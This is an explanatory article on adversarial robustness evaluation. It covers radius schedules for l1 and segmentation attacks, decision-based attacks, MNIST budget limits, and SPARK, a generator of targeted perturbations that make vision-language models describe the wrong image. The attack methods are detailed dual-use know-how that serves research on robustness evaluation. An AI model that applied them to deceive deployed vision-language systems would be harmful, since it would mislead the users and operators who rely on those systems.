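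In each phase, the attack measures the change from the original image, which the faulty attack on the ensemble defence did not do. When a phase ends, the attack projects its output onto the next, smaller set and restarts l1-APGD from there.

When the attack restarts, it also has to reset its record of the best input so far. An input from the first phase will often have a higher loss than any input within a radius of 12, because the first phase allowed larger changes. If the code kept that record, it could return an input whose perturbation is up to three times the budget.

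Croce and Hein plot the multi-ε results only from iteration 60 onwards, because accuracy measured earlier would be for a budget of 36 or 24 rather than 12. The difference could be large. Their own l1-trained model keeps 61.3% accuracy under the attack at ε = 12 and 50.6% at ε = 16, a drop of more than ten points for a budget one third larger. Its accuracy would be lower still at 24 or 36.

### Why a wider start helps under l1

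With two pixel values, the changes within an l1 budget form a diamond. At each corner, one value changes by the whole budget and the other doesn't change. With three values, the shape is an octahedron, where one value changes at each corner and two change along each edge. With 3,072 values, the shape's low-dimensional faces correspond to these corners and edges, and on them a few values change while the rest stay exactly the same.

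Croce and Hein argue that the most harmful changes probably lie on these faces. If the loss were linear and pixel values had no limits, the best attack would put the entire budget into the single value with the largest gradient. Because a value can't change further in the same direction once it reaches 0 or 1, the attack has to put the remaining budget into other values, one after another. For random images and gradients at ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculate that the best linear step changes about 25 values on average.

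Such a face is hard to reach from inside the small ball. Once the attack has used up its budget of 12, it can change one value more only by changing others less, and it may take many iterations to bring thousands of unimportant values back to exactly zero change. In a ball of radius 36, the same input uses only a third of the budget, so the attack can change the important values first and deal with the others later.

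Projection then removes most of the small changes. Suppose five values have changed by 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 2.0, and the next radius is 1.0. The projection subtracts 0.3 from each change, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Only the two largest changes remain, so the input is now on a low-dimensional face of the l1 ball.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a wider start always helps. A network's loss is not linear, so the best direction within a budget of 36 may differ from the best one within 12. The last phase still has to search, which is presumably why it gets the largest share of the iterations.

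### The measured gain over a single radius

Croce and Hein compared the two forms on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, running each for 100 iterations against two models, one trained for l1 robustness and one for l2. On both models, the multi-ε form reached a higher loss and lower accuracy than the single-radius form. It spent only 40 iterations within the budget, but overtook the other attacks after a few of them. Croce and Hein show the gain only as curves, without giving numbers.

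The paper's tables contain only the multi-ε form, so the differences they show combine the effects of several improvements. On the l2-trained model at ε = 12, multi-ε l1-APGD leaves 27.1% accuracy, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE, an older l1 version of PGD. The exact projection and the adaptive steps account for some of those 5.2 points. The single-radius form beat the older PGD attacks with 25 iterations to their 100, so the wider start cannot be the main reason for l1-APGD's advantage over them.

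The same tables include two models trained for l∞, l2 and l1 robustness together. Their reported l1 accuracies at ε = 12 were 54.0% and 53.0%, but Croce and Hein measured 46.8% and 46.5% with a set of attacks that includes ten multi-ε runs. These are better estimates for the same budget because every adversarial input they counted lay within 12, even though the multi-ε search began at 36.

Croce and Hein use a similar method in an attack that needs no gradients. Their l1 version of Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, multiplies each candidate change by three before projecting it back into the budget. The original Square Attack creates changes at the edge of the budget and then clips them to the pixel range, which worked poorly under l1. On a model with heavy gradient masking, their version reduces accuracy to 20.2%. l1-APGD reduces it to 41.4%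 with its usual 100 iterations, since a wider start doesn't help much when the gradients that guide the search are misleading.

### Image segmentation: many predictions at once

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel in an image, such as dog, sofa or background. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels it labels correctly. An attack on a segmentation model tries to change every pixel's prediction with a single perturbation, while an attack on a classifier has to change only one prediction per image. Training images for PASCAL-VOC, a standard dataset with twenty object classes and a background class, can measure 473 × 473 pixels, which means over 220,000 predictions per image.

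Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, found that attacks on segmentation models often get stuck. The usual loss adds up a term for each pixel, and a step that raises the term for one pixel can lower it for another. The loss also keeps growing for pixels that the model already gets wrong, so the attack keeps raising their loss when it should concentrate on the rest. One remedy is to mask out the misclassified pixels, but later steps may then turn some of them back to the correct class, and the attack can end up going back and forth.

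The researchers inferred from two observations that the search was stopping too early. First, when they ran the attack with several losses and kept the worst result for each image, accuracy was well below that of any single run, so each run had missed changes that other runs found. Second, accuracy fell steadily as ε grew. If gradient masking had been the problem, a larger budget would probably have helped the attack much less. The researchers acknowledge that the first observation could also be explained by different losses suiting different images.

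The segmentation attack adapts the l1 schedule to l∞, with smaller multiples of ε. It splits its iterations 3:3:4 between radii of 2ε, 1.5ε and ε. For a final budget of 8/255 and 300 iterations, the attack spends 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. Between phases, it projects the best input from the last phase into the next limit.

### Shrinking the radius, adding iterations or restarting

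An evaluator with more compute could also use it for extra iterations or restarts at the stated budget. Croce and colleagues compared three ways of spending 300 iterations per image:

- one run with a shrinking radius
- one run of 300 iterations at the final radius
- three runs of 100 iterations at the final radius, each from a new random start, keeping the best result

The tests used final budgets of 8/255 and 12/255 on an adversarially trained PASCAL-VOC model, with several losses. The shrinking radius gave the lowest pixel accuracy in almost every case, and the improvement was largest at 12/255. It was also the stronger attack when comparing the worst result over all losses. The compute and the final limit were the same, so the schedule must be responsible for the difference.

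This is better evidence for a wider start than a comparison with an older attack, but the results again appear only in a graph. The first version of the paper gives a rough idea of their size. At 12/255, the lowest accuracy across the losses was 31.9% with 100 iterations at a fixed radius and 27.4% with 300 iterations and a shrinking radius. That 4.5-point drop includes the effect of tripling the iterations. The corresponding drop at 8/255 was 1.1 points, and at 4/255 the accuracy was 88.3% in both settings.

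More iterations alone would eventually stop helping. With the shrinking radius, going from 50 to 300 iterations lowered accuracy substantially, but going from 300 to 500 lowered it by only about 0.1 points at 8/255 and 12/255.

### A larger final budget and a better attack

An attack's final radius affects the score far more directly than its starting radius. Croce and colleagues trained their PASCAL-VOC models on l∞ changes of up to 4/255, starting from an ImageNet classifier that was already robust at that radius. Their tests at 8/255 and 12/255 therefore end at two and three times the training budget, and the first phases of the attack use even larger radii.

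The full set of attacks, called SEA, runs the shrinking schedule once for each of three losses and keeps the worst result per image. It is compared with CosPGD, an earlier segmentation attack that gives less weight to pixels the model already misclassifies confidently.

| Final budget | Multiple of the training budget | Radius of the first phase in SEA | Pixel accuracy under SEA | Pixel accuracy under CosPGD | Difference in points |
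|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1 | 8/255 | 88.6% | 89.0% | 0.4 |
| 8/255 | 2 | 16/255 | 71.7% | 77.8% | 6.1 |
| 12/255 | 3 | 24/255 | 28.1% | 56.6% | 28.5 |

In the SEA column, raising the final budget from 4/255 to 12/255 with the same attack method lowers accuracy by 60.5 points. Each row compares attacks at a fixed budget. The better attack lowers accuracy by 28.5 points more than the weaker one at 12/255, but by only 0.4 points more at 4/255, the budget the model was trained for.

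The first row is also evidence that starting outside the budget does not lower scores unfairly. SEA begins at 8/255 there, twice what the model was trained to withstand, yet the accuracy barely differs from that under CosPGD. An input that the model gets wrong at 8/255 lowers its score at 4/255 only if the attack can bring that input back within 4/255 and keep it misclassified.

The 28.1% figure is correct for 12/255, but it does not show whether the model fails at its stated budget. Reporting only this figure beside another model's result at 4/255 would make the training look nearly useless. CosPGD's 56.6%, by contrast, would make the model look twice as robust at 12/255 as SEA shows it to be.

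The radius schedule doesn't account for all of the difference between SEA and CosPGD. SEA uses three runs of 300 iterations, while Croce and colleagues gave CosPGD a single run of 300. They also wrote their own version of CosPGD because no code was available, and chose its step size with a small search. SEA's best single run, which masks pixels that are already misclassified, left 31.5% at 12/255. A single run of the same length as CosPGD's therefore accounts for about 25 points of the 28.5-point difference.

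Much of that probably comes from the loss. In the first version of the paper, the researchers used APGD at a fixed radius with 100 iterations and changed only the loss. At 12/255, CosPGD's loss left about 56% and the masked loss left 38.8%. The shrinking radius also seems to help, but less than the better loss does.

Pixel accuracy can also hide errors on small objects. Segmentation researchers often report mean intersection over union (mIoU) as well, which divides the overlap between the predicted and correct areas for each class by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. Under SEA the model's mIoU is 64.9% at 4/255, 34.6% at 8/255 and 5.5% at 12/255. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 therefore cuts mIoU by almost half, while pixel accuracy falls by about a fifth.

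Random variation is too small to explain the larger differences. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation of pixel accuracy under SEA was 0.1 points at 4/255, 0.3 at 8/255 and 0.2 at 12/255.

### The wider start in the corrected test of the ensemble defence

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked the ensemble defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, applying the original 3ε, 2ε and ε schedule to an l∞ budget of 8/255. Their APGD attack used 100 iterations by default, so it ran 30 at 24/255, 30 at 16/255 and 40 at 8/255. APGD's code already included this schedule as an option, but it is off by default.

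They added the option to an attack that already transferred changes from an easier model and averaged gradients over the defence's randomness. The figures are averages and standard deviations across ten runs on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with transfer and averaging | 16.4% ± 2.2 | 16.8% ± 1.3 |
| The same with a larger initial radius | 15.3% ± 2.7 | 16.0% ± 1.5 |
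| The same with 1,000 iterations in total | 13.8% ± 2.5 | 15.9% ± 1.7 |

The larger radius lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100. Each difference amounts to about one of the 100 images and is smaller than the spread between runs. Even averaged over ten runs, each difference is only about as large as its standard error, so the results are consistent with either a small benefit or none.

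This doesn't contradict the gains under l1 or in segmentation. Under an l∞ budget, every pixel value can use the full ε at once, so the attack doesn't have to choose a few important values to change. A classifier also makes only one prediction per image. The main obstacles to attacking this defence were gradient masking and randomness, and the transfer and averaging had probably removed most of them before Zhang and colleagues widened the starting budget.

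The test also shows that the starting radius matters little when the projection is correct. This attack started at 24/255, the limit the faulty attack had reached by its third round, but it had to bring each image back to 8/255. It therefore left far more accuracy than the faulty attack, which left almost none.

### Attacks that begin with a misclassified input

Some attacks begin even further away. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the class that the model predicts, without scores or gradients. Small changes to a correctly classified image usually return the same answer every time, which gives the attacker no sense of direction. The attack therefore starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, write the goal as

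min over x* of D(x, x*) subject to f(x*) ≠ y

where D is the distance between the original x and the altered input x*. Each round proposes a change that would bring x* closer to x, asks the model for its prediction, and accepts the change only if the result meets the attack's conditions. Score-based attacks, which also see the model's confidence in each class, usually work in the opposite direction. They start from a correctly classified input and try to cross the decision boundary while staying within ε.

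Suppose the starting image differs from the original by up to 120 levels. The attack tries the point halfway between them, at 60 levels, and the model is still wrong. At 30 levels the model is right, and at 45 it is wrong again. The attack narrows down the boundary, then looks for a closer point in another direction. If it ends at 20 levels, the misclassified image it has found is outside the 8/255 budget, so the original image still counts as robust at that budget unless another attack finds a misclassified image within it.

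Attacks with access to gradients can also work this way. Croce and Hein's l1 tests included one called B&B, which normally starts from random noise that the model misclassifies. It failed to find any, so they started it from random CIFAR-100 photographs instead. On their l1-trained model at ε = 12, B&B with ten restarts left 59.9% accuracy, almost the same as the 60.3% left by ten runs of l1-APGD, which spent its early iterations within a radius of 36.

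An attack that starts outside the budget can also fail to get back inside it. Croce and Hein tested ZO-ADMM, a black-box attack that searches for the smallest l1 change that causes a misclassification, with 5,000 queries per image. It usually found changes that caused misclassification but could not shrink them to the budget of 12 within those queries. On the l1-trained model it lowered accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.3%, while their version of Square Attack lowered it to 71.8%. If they had counted every misclassified image without checking the size of the change, ZO-ADMM would have looked much stronger than Square Attack.

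One run of an attack that minimises the change gives results for every budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) record the smallest harmful change d(x) that an attack finds for each image. The measured robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. Suppose five images can withstand changes of up to 3, 6, 9, 12 and 20 levels, and the attack finds harmful changes of 4, 7, 10, 14 and 22. At a budget of 8, three images remain, so the measured accuracy is 60%, which is correct. At 13, the measured accuracy is 40% but the true figure is 20%, because the attack missed a smaller harmful change to the fourth image. The measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the true accuracy at every budget.

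Sets of such attacks can compete with AutoAttack, which searches at one chosen ε. Scionis and colleagues tested their sets on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. The l2 set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences with up to 4,000 queries, the l1 set on all 13 with 12,000 queries, and the l∞ set on as many as 10.

The same approach has worked less well in segmentation. Croce and colleagues compared their attacks with ALMA prox, which searches for the smallest l∞ change that makes the model mislabel 99% of an image's pixels. In a test on a robust model with 160 PASCAL-VOC images, ALMA prox found no such change within 32/255 for 77% of the images after 500 iterations. APGD with the masked loss succeeded on all of them after 300 iterations.

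The rule about the final input assumes that the attacker can search freely before submitting anything. This is true in a white-box test, but a decision-based attacker has to send intermediate images to the model being attacked. If the threat model limited every query to ε, that attacker could not start from an unrelated photograph, but could still start a search at any distance on a private substitute model.

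## A learned starting point made for twice the budget: vision-language models

An attack that starts outside its budget normally keeps searching once it is back inside. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that further search. They took perturbations made for an l∞ budget of 16/255 and shrank them to fit 8/255. The shrunk perturbations succeeded at most 5.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for perturbations made for 8/255. An evaluator who relied on the shrunk perturbations would make models look too robust, whereas the faulty attack on the ensemble defence made a model look too weak.

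### Making a model describe the wrong image

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in words. The attacks in this study are targeted. The attacker has a source image, perhaps of a dog, and a target image, perhaps of a teapot, and changes the source slightly so that the model describes a teapot. The attacker can't see the model's internals, so the search relies on surrogate vision encoders, which are public networks that turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. With M encoders E₁ to E_M, a source image x and a target image t, the attack looks for

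max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/M) · Σ sim( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(t) )

where sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are. The attacker then hopes that a change that fools the encoders will also fool the model.

The strongest gradient attack in the study is PRAFAttack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It takes 300 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 16/255. It compares the two images at some of the encoders' intermediate layers as well as at the last one. The attack starts with a coarse version of the target image and adds detail in two later stages.

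Shahgir and colleagues argue that such attacks need hundreds of steps partly because they start from random noise, which contains no information about either image. Their alternative, SPARK, is a small neural network that supplies the starting perturbation. It receives the source image, the encoders' output for the target image and the current perturbation, and it revises the perturbation four times. Each revision updates a number h for every pixel value and converts it into a change:

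δ = ε · tanh(h)

The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no change can exceed ε and SPARK needs no projection. Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK on 50,400 pairs of images with ε = 16/255, using PRAFAttack's loss. Once trained, it handles a new pair without computing gradients and needs less than 1% of the computation of a 300-step PRAFAttack.

### What counts as a success

The researchers used three test sets of 1,000 image pairs each. One has new images from the 800 ImageNet classes used to train SPARK, another has images from 200 classes left out of its training, and the third comes from ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs. Six openly available vision-language models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, described each altered image in one short sentence and its target in another. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a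 score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The success rates are averages over the six models.

Unlike with robust accuracy, a higher rate here means a less robust model. The rates also depend on which language model judges the descriptions. When Shahgir and colleagues rescored the same descriptions from one set of attacks with a different judge, PRAFAttack's success rate rose from 72.6% to 82.4%. The two judges' scores were closely correlated (0.94), so comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the rates themselves.

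SPARK helped at 16/255, the budget it was trained for. On the familiar classes, SPARK alone succeeded 53.4% of the time. PRAFAttack reached 61.6% from random noise and 69.0% from SPARK's output, and with SPARK's start it reached 63.4% after only 50 steps. Two other gradient attacks, which use different losses, gained 11.4 and 15.3 points from starting with SPARK's output.

### Rescaling and clipping

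There are two simple ways to fit a perturbation made for 16/255 into 8/255. Rescaling multiplies every change by one half. Clipping leaves changes of up to eight levels alone and cuts larger ones to eight. Suppose SPARK changes four pixel values as follows, in units of 1/255:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for 16/255 | 16 | −12 | 6 | 2 |
| Rescaled to 8/255 | 8 | −6 | 3 | 1 |
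| Clipped to 8/255 | 8 | −8 | 6 | 2 |

Both results satisfy the l∞ limit. Rescaling keeps the proportions between the changes but shrinks all of them. Clipping keeps more of the total change but alters the pattern, because the first value had changed more than the second and now they change equally. Clipping is the usual projection for an l∞ budget. If every change had been 16 or −16, both methods would give the same result.

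Shahgir and colleagues also tried clipping the random starting noise and the output of each revision, which lets SPARK respond to the smaller perturbation at each step. Finally, they trained a new version of SPARK with ε = 8/255 and kept the other settings the same.

### Success rates at 8/255

| Attack | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK trained at 16/255, rescaled | 2.6% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
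| SPARK trained at 16/255, clipped once | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| SPARK trained at 16/255, clipped at every revision | 5.3% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| SPARK trained at 8/255 | 22.1% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 22.5% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps, starting from SPARK trained at 8/255 | 25.4% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| PRAFAttack, 600 steps | 25.0% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| PRAFAttack, 600 steps, starting from SPARK trained at 8/255 | 26.8% | 23.3% | 23.8% |

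A smaller budget makes the task harder for any attack, and PRAFAttack drops from 61.6% to 22.5% on the familiar classes. Even with retraining, SPARK drops from 53.4% at 16/255 to 22.1% at 8/255, so a loss of 31.3 points is unavoidable for this kind of generator. Clipping the old perturbations instead of retraining lowers the result by another 18.3 points because the two budgets don't match.

Clipping at every revision helped only a little. SPARK had learned to revise perturbations that could grow to 16/255, so its revisions were probably poorly suited to a limit half that size.

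Some of the few remaining successes may be luck. Before rescaling, SPARK did far worse on ObjectNet than on the familiar classes (19.9% against 53.4%), but after rescaling it did slightly better on ObjectNet. Some ObjectNet pairs may have similar descriptions to begin with. A success rate for unaltered images would show whether this is the case, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Retraining worked, but it takes a lot of computation. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that training SPARK requires as much computation as about 230,000 runs of PRAFAttack with the same three encoders, and an attacker would need roughly that much again for each new budget.

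On the familiar classes, starting PRAFAttack from the retrained SPARK helped about as much as doubling its steps. The gain at 300 steps was similar on all three test sets, between 2.7 and 3.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 600 steps the gain was below two points on all three sets and below one point on the unseen classes, which could easily be noise. The researchers ran significance tests only at 16/255. Their 8/255 results also come from a single recent preprint, with one retrained generator and one gradient attack. The code and trained models are public, so other groups can repeat the test.

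### Why shrinking can destroy the effect

Shrinking the best perturbation for a large budget gives the best one for a smaller budget if the classifier is linear, but in a deep network the best pattern can depend on the budget.

Suppose an attacker can choose between two patterns, and an attack succeeds if its effect is at least 5. The effect of pattern A grows with the square of its size, while that of pattern B grows in proportion to its size:

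| | Effect at 16/255 | Effect at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 16 | 4 |
| Pattern B | 12 | 6 |

A generator trained at 16/255 would learn to produce pattern A, because it has the larger effect at that budget. Pattern A fails when it is halved to fit 8/255, although pattern B would have succeeded at that size. A generator trained at 8/255 would learn pattern B.

Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that patterns change with the budget. With one transfer attack on image classifiers, larger budgets produced perturbations with clearer features of a particular class, such as "bubble". They compared budgets of about 3/255 and 10/255, so the result supports the explanation only by analogy. If SPARK at 16/255 adds a faint teapot over the dog, halving the perturbation may make the teapot too weak to matter, while an attack designed for 8/255 might rely on something else.

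The cut-off of 0.5 exaggerates the drop, since a description that moves only part of the way towards the target counts as a complete failure. But it can't explain the whole drop, because the average similarity score on the familiar classes was 0.28 for the retrained SPARK and only 0.10 for the clipped perturbations.

### A poor attack can still be a useful start

Shahgir and colleagues tested the shrunk perturbations only as finished attacks and did not run PRAFAttack from them, so the low success rates do not show that the perturbations would be bad starting points. SPARK's own results suggest that an attack can be less successful by itself and still be a useful starting point. At 16/255, SPARK alone was much less successful on ObjectNet than on the familiar classes, yet starting from it improved PRAFAttack by 9.0 points on ObjectNet and 7.4 on the familiar classes.

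An attack with many steps can also easily move away from a bad start. With PRAFAttack's usual step size of 1/255, a pixel's perturbation can cross the whole allowed range, from −8/255 to 8/255, in 16 of the 300 steps. The gradients may still lead the attack to a worse result than it would have reached from noise.

The segmentation attack by Croce and colleagues also started at twice its final l∞ budget, but the larger start made the attack stronger. The most important difference is probably that they kept optimising after each reduction in the radius. They also reduced the radius in two smaller steps, so the attack never halved a perturbation at once.

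The tasks differ too. Croce and colleagues could follow the gradients of the model under attack, while SPARK's perturbations had to transfer from surrogate encoders to unfamiliar models. In the segmentation task, each wrongly labelled pixel counted towards the result, so a weakened perturbation could still do some damage. SPARK's perturbations had to make the model describe one particular image.

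To separate these explanations, someone would have to run PRAFAttack at 8/255 from random noise, from a clipped 16/255 perturbation and from a perturbation made for 8/255, with the same number of steps each time. Another run, with the radius gradually reduced from 16/255 to 8/255, would show whether this also works for attacks that have to transfer.

### Other work on where attacks start

Other studies support the idea that random noise is a poor starting point for an attack. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) found that random starts near an image barely change a classifier's output, so restarting from new noise often repeats nearly the same search. The paper's method first pushes the output in a random direction, which raised the average distance between the outputs of different starts from 0.38 to 6.41 on a robust CIFAR-10 model. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive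 Auto Attack* (2022) instead chooses new directions based on those that led to earlier successes.

*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) had already used a trained generator to supply starting perturbations during adversarial training. The generator needs gradients from the model under attack, so a developer training that model can use it but an attacker without access can't. For vision-language models, *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) generates an image of the desired answer, then searches for a perturbation within ε that makes the vision encoder's output for the source image similar to its output for the generated one. The main attack starts from that perturbation. Both stages use the same ε, so the method can't show what happens when the starting perturbation has a different budget from the attack.

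*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) comes closest to testing a mismatch, although between models and not between budgets. Its attacker first finds a candidate image on surrogate models and then uses it as the start of a black-box search on the real target. The search measures every change from the original image, with an l∞ limit of 0.05 on CIFAR-10. With one of the two search methods, the results were:

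| Target model | Surrogate models | Reduction in queries per success | Candidates that were better starts than the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 35.7% | 87.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 20.5% | 95.5% |

For both targets, surrogates trained in the same way as the target gave better starts. When ordinary surrogates supplied the starts for attacking the adversarially trained model, 269 of the 1,000 candidates were worse than the original image, so a valid but badly matched start can set an attack back on individual images. The search still succeeded on 65.3% of images from those candidates, compared with 64.3% from the originals, so the mismatch removed most of the benefit of an informed start but did not make the attack weaker overall.

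## MNIST at ε = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5: budgets too large for the task

A robustness test can mislead if its budget is too large, even when every altered image stays within that budget. On MNIST at an l∞ budget of 0.5, no classifier can do better than one that gives the same answer to every image. At 0.4, a person with an image editor can turn most digits into different ones. Researchers have nevertheless reported high accuracy at both budgets.

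### How 0.3 became the usual budget

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and the task is to identify the digit in each. The images are 28 × 28 pixels, with white digits on a black background. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and most are close to 0 or 1.

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 in 2017, then released it with a public challenge that held attackers to the same limit. Later researchers mostly kept this budget, presumably so that they could compare results. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, calls it the most common bound for MNIST defences. An ε of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

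MNIST can withstand such large changes because the digit and the background start so far apart:

| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest an attacker can make a white pixel | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Brightest an attacker can make a black pixel | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Remaining gap | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a classifier could undo any change smaller than 0.5 by rounding each pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* proves a version of this for a simplified task with two classes of black-and-white images. The best classifier rounds first and loses no accuracy at any budget below 0.5, but at 0.5 its accuracy falls to chance. Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels along their edges, so rounding would not work perfectly on them.

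### The limit at 0.5

The proof for real MNIST images is short. Every pixel value xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so

|xᵢ − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns all 10,000 test images into the same grey square.

A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If it calls the grey square a 1, the attack succeeds on every image that isn't a 1. The classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed the share of test images in the class it chooses, and the largest class is the ones, with 1,135 images:

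robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 ≤ 1,135 / 10,000 = 11.35%

A classifier that answers "1" to everything reaches this limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how it was trained, so no defence can exceed the limit. The limit also holds for every budget above 0.5. At a budget of 1.0, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so a classifier that ever gives two different answers has a robust accuracy of zero.

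A randomised classifier may give different answers to the grey square on different runs. Let p_c be the probability that it answers c, and s_c the share of test images in class c. If the evaluator submits the grey square for every image, the expected accuracy is

Σ s_c · p_c ≤ max s_c = 11.35%

because an average of the class shares can't exceed the largest one. A classifier that answers "1" half the time and "7" half the time would average 10.8%, since 10.28% of the test digits are sevens. A single run can exceed 11.35% by luck, but not by much. For a classifier that picks one of the ten digits at random for each image, the standard deviation over 10,000 images is only 0.3 points.

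The scoring rule affects the score more than luck does. Suppose the evaluator runs the classifier ten times on each attacked image and counts the image as robust if any answer is right. Random guessing would then score 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the score measures the chance of at least one correct guess in ten.

### An impossible claim at a security conference

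Carlini used the grey-image argument against Sabre, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference. According to Carlini, a graph in the Sabre paper showed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an l∞ budget of 0.5. He gives the highest possible accuracy as 10%, which would be correct if the ten classes were equally common. The actual limit is 11.35%, still far below 60%.

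Robust accuracy depends on the worst input within the budget, and here the evaluator already knows a very damaging one, the uniform grey square. PGD might never find it, so a graph labelled "accuracy under PGD" could correctly show 60%. But an attack that leaves 60% accuracy where one fixed image would leave at most 11.35% is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

Carlini points to a second warning sign in the Sabre paper, which reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. The paper explained that its defence improves accuracy by removing noise from the input. Carlini answers that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones the paper used.

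The grey-image argument shows that the evaluation was wrong at 0.5, but finding out how robust Sabre is at 0.3 took a working attack. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces Sabre's high scores to gradient masking caused by a bug in the evaluation code. The code replaced the gradient of the defence's input transformation with an approximation, a technique meant for components that have no useful gradient. Removing this replacement, a one-line change, reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

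The authors said that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version. It contained a component that they said they had left out of the original paper for lack of space. The new code needed a gradient approximation at a step that rounds pixel values but lacked one. Carlini added it and broke the defence again. He broke a third version by disabling one line.

Carlini also criticises a defence from the previous year's conference. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, although pixel values span only 1.0. An evaluator can reject this result without knowing how the defence works.

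### Training at 0.4 and above

The grey-image proof doesn't apply to budgets below 0.5, because an attacker with a budget of 0.4, for example, can't change a pure black or white pixel to mid-grey (0.5). Early attempts to train at 0.4 failed anyway. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained Mądry and colleagues' network at ten budgets and tested each version with PGD at the same budget used to train it.

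| Training and test ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 0.7 | 10.28% | 10.28% |

The figures from 0.4 upwards match the shares of ones and sevens in the test set. These networks had almost certainly learned to label every image "1", or "7" at 0.7, which is why the attack didn't lower their accuracy. Sharma and Chen concluded that the network can't be trained successfully above 0.3, which they found understandable because the distortion is so visible at larger budgets.

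No training method can do better than that from 0.5 upwards, but at 0.4 the poor result came from the training method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* took a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it at 0.4 for five more passes through the data. The network then had 98% clean accuracy and 90% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at 0.4. Raising ε from zero by 0.01 per pass gave 91%. A network trained only at 0.3 scored 15% at 0.4.

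The same method seemed to work even at 0.5, where the trained network scored 80% under the version of PGD used in training. The researchers knew the network could not be that robust, so they tried stronger attacks. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced accuracy to 30%, and 2,000 steps that followed the actual gradient instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. Replacing every image with the same grey square would have reduced it further, to at most 11.35%. The stronger attacks barely changed the result at 0.4, which suggests that the 90% figure there is real.

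### Changing the digit within the budget

A network that keeps its original answer on 90% of digits at ε = 0.4 appears very robust, but whether those answers are correct depends on what the altered images show. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes two opposite errors that a classifier f can make on an altered image x* within the budget. Let O(x) be the class that people see in an image x.

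| | What people see | What the classifier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based adversarial example | O(x*) = O(x) | f(x*) ≠ f(x) |
| Invariance-based adversarial example | O(x*) ≠ O(x) | f(x*) = f(x) |

In the usual adversarial example, called sensitivity-based, the digit is still a 3 but the classifier changes its answer. In an invariance-based example, the digit has been changed from a 3 to a 5 but the classifier still answers "3". Robust accuracy uses the original label, so it counts the second error as correct.

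The researchers made invariance-based examples in two ways. The first, an automated attack, rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find one that closely matched the original. It then moved each pixel of the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed. In the second, one researcher altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

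Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

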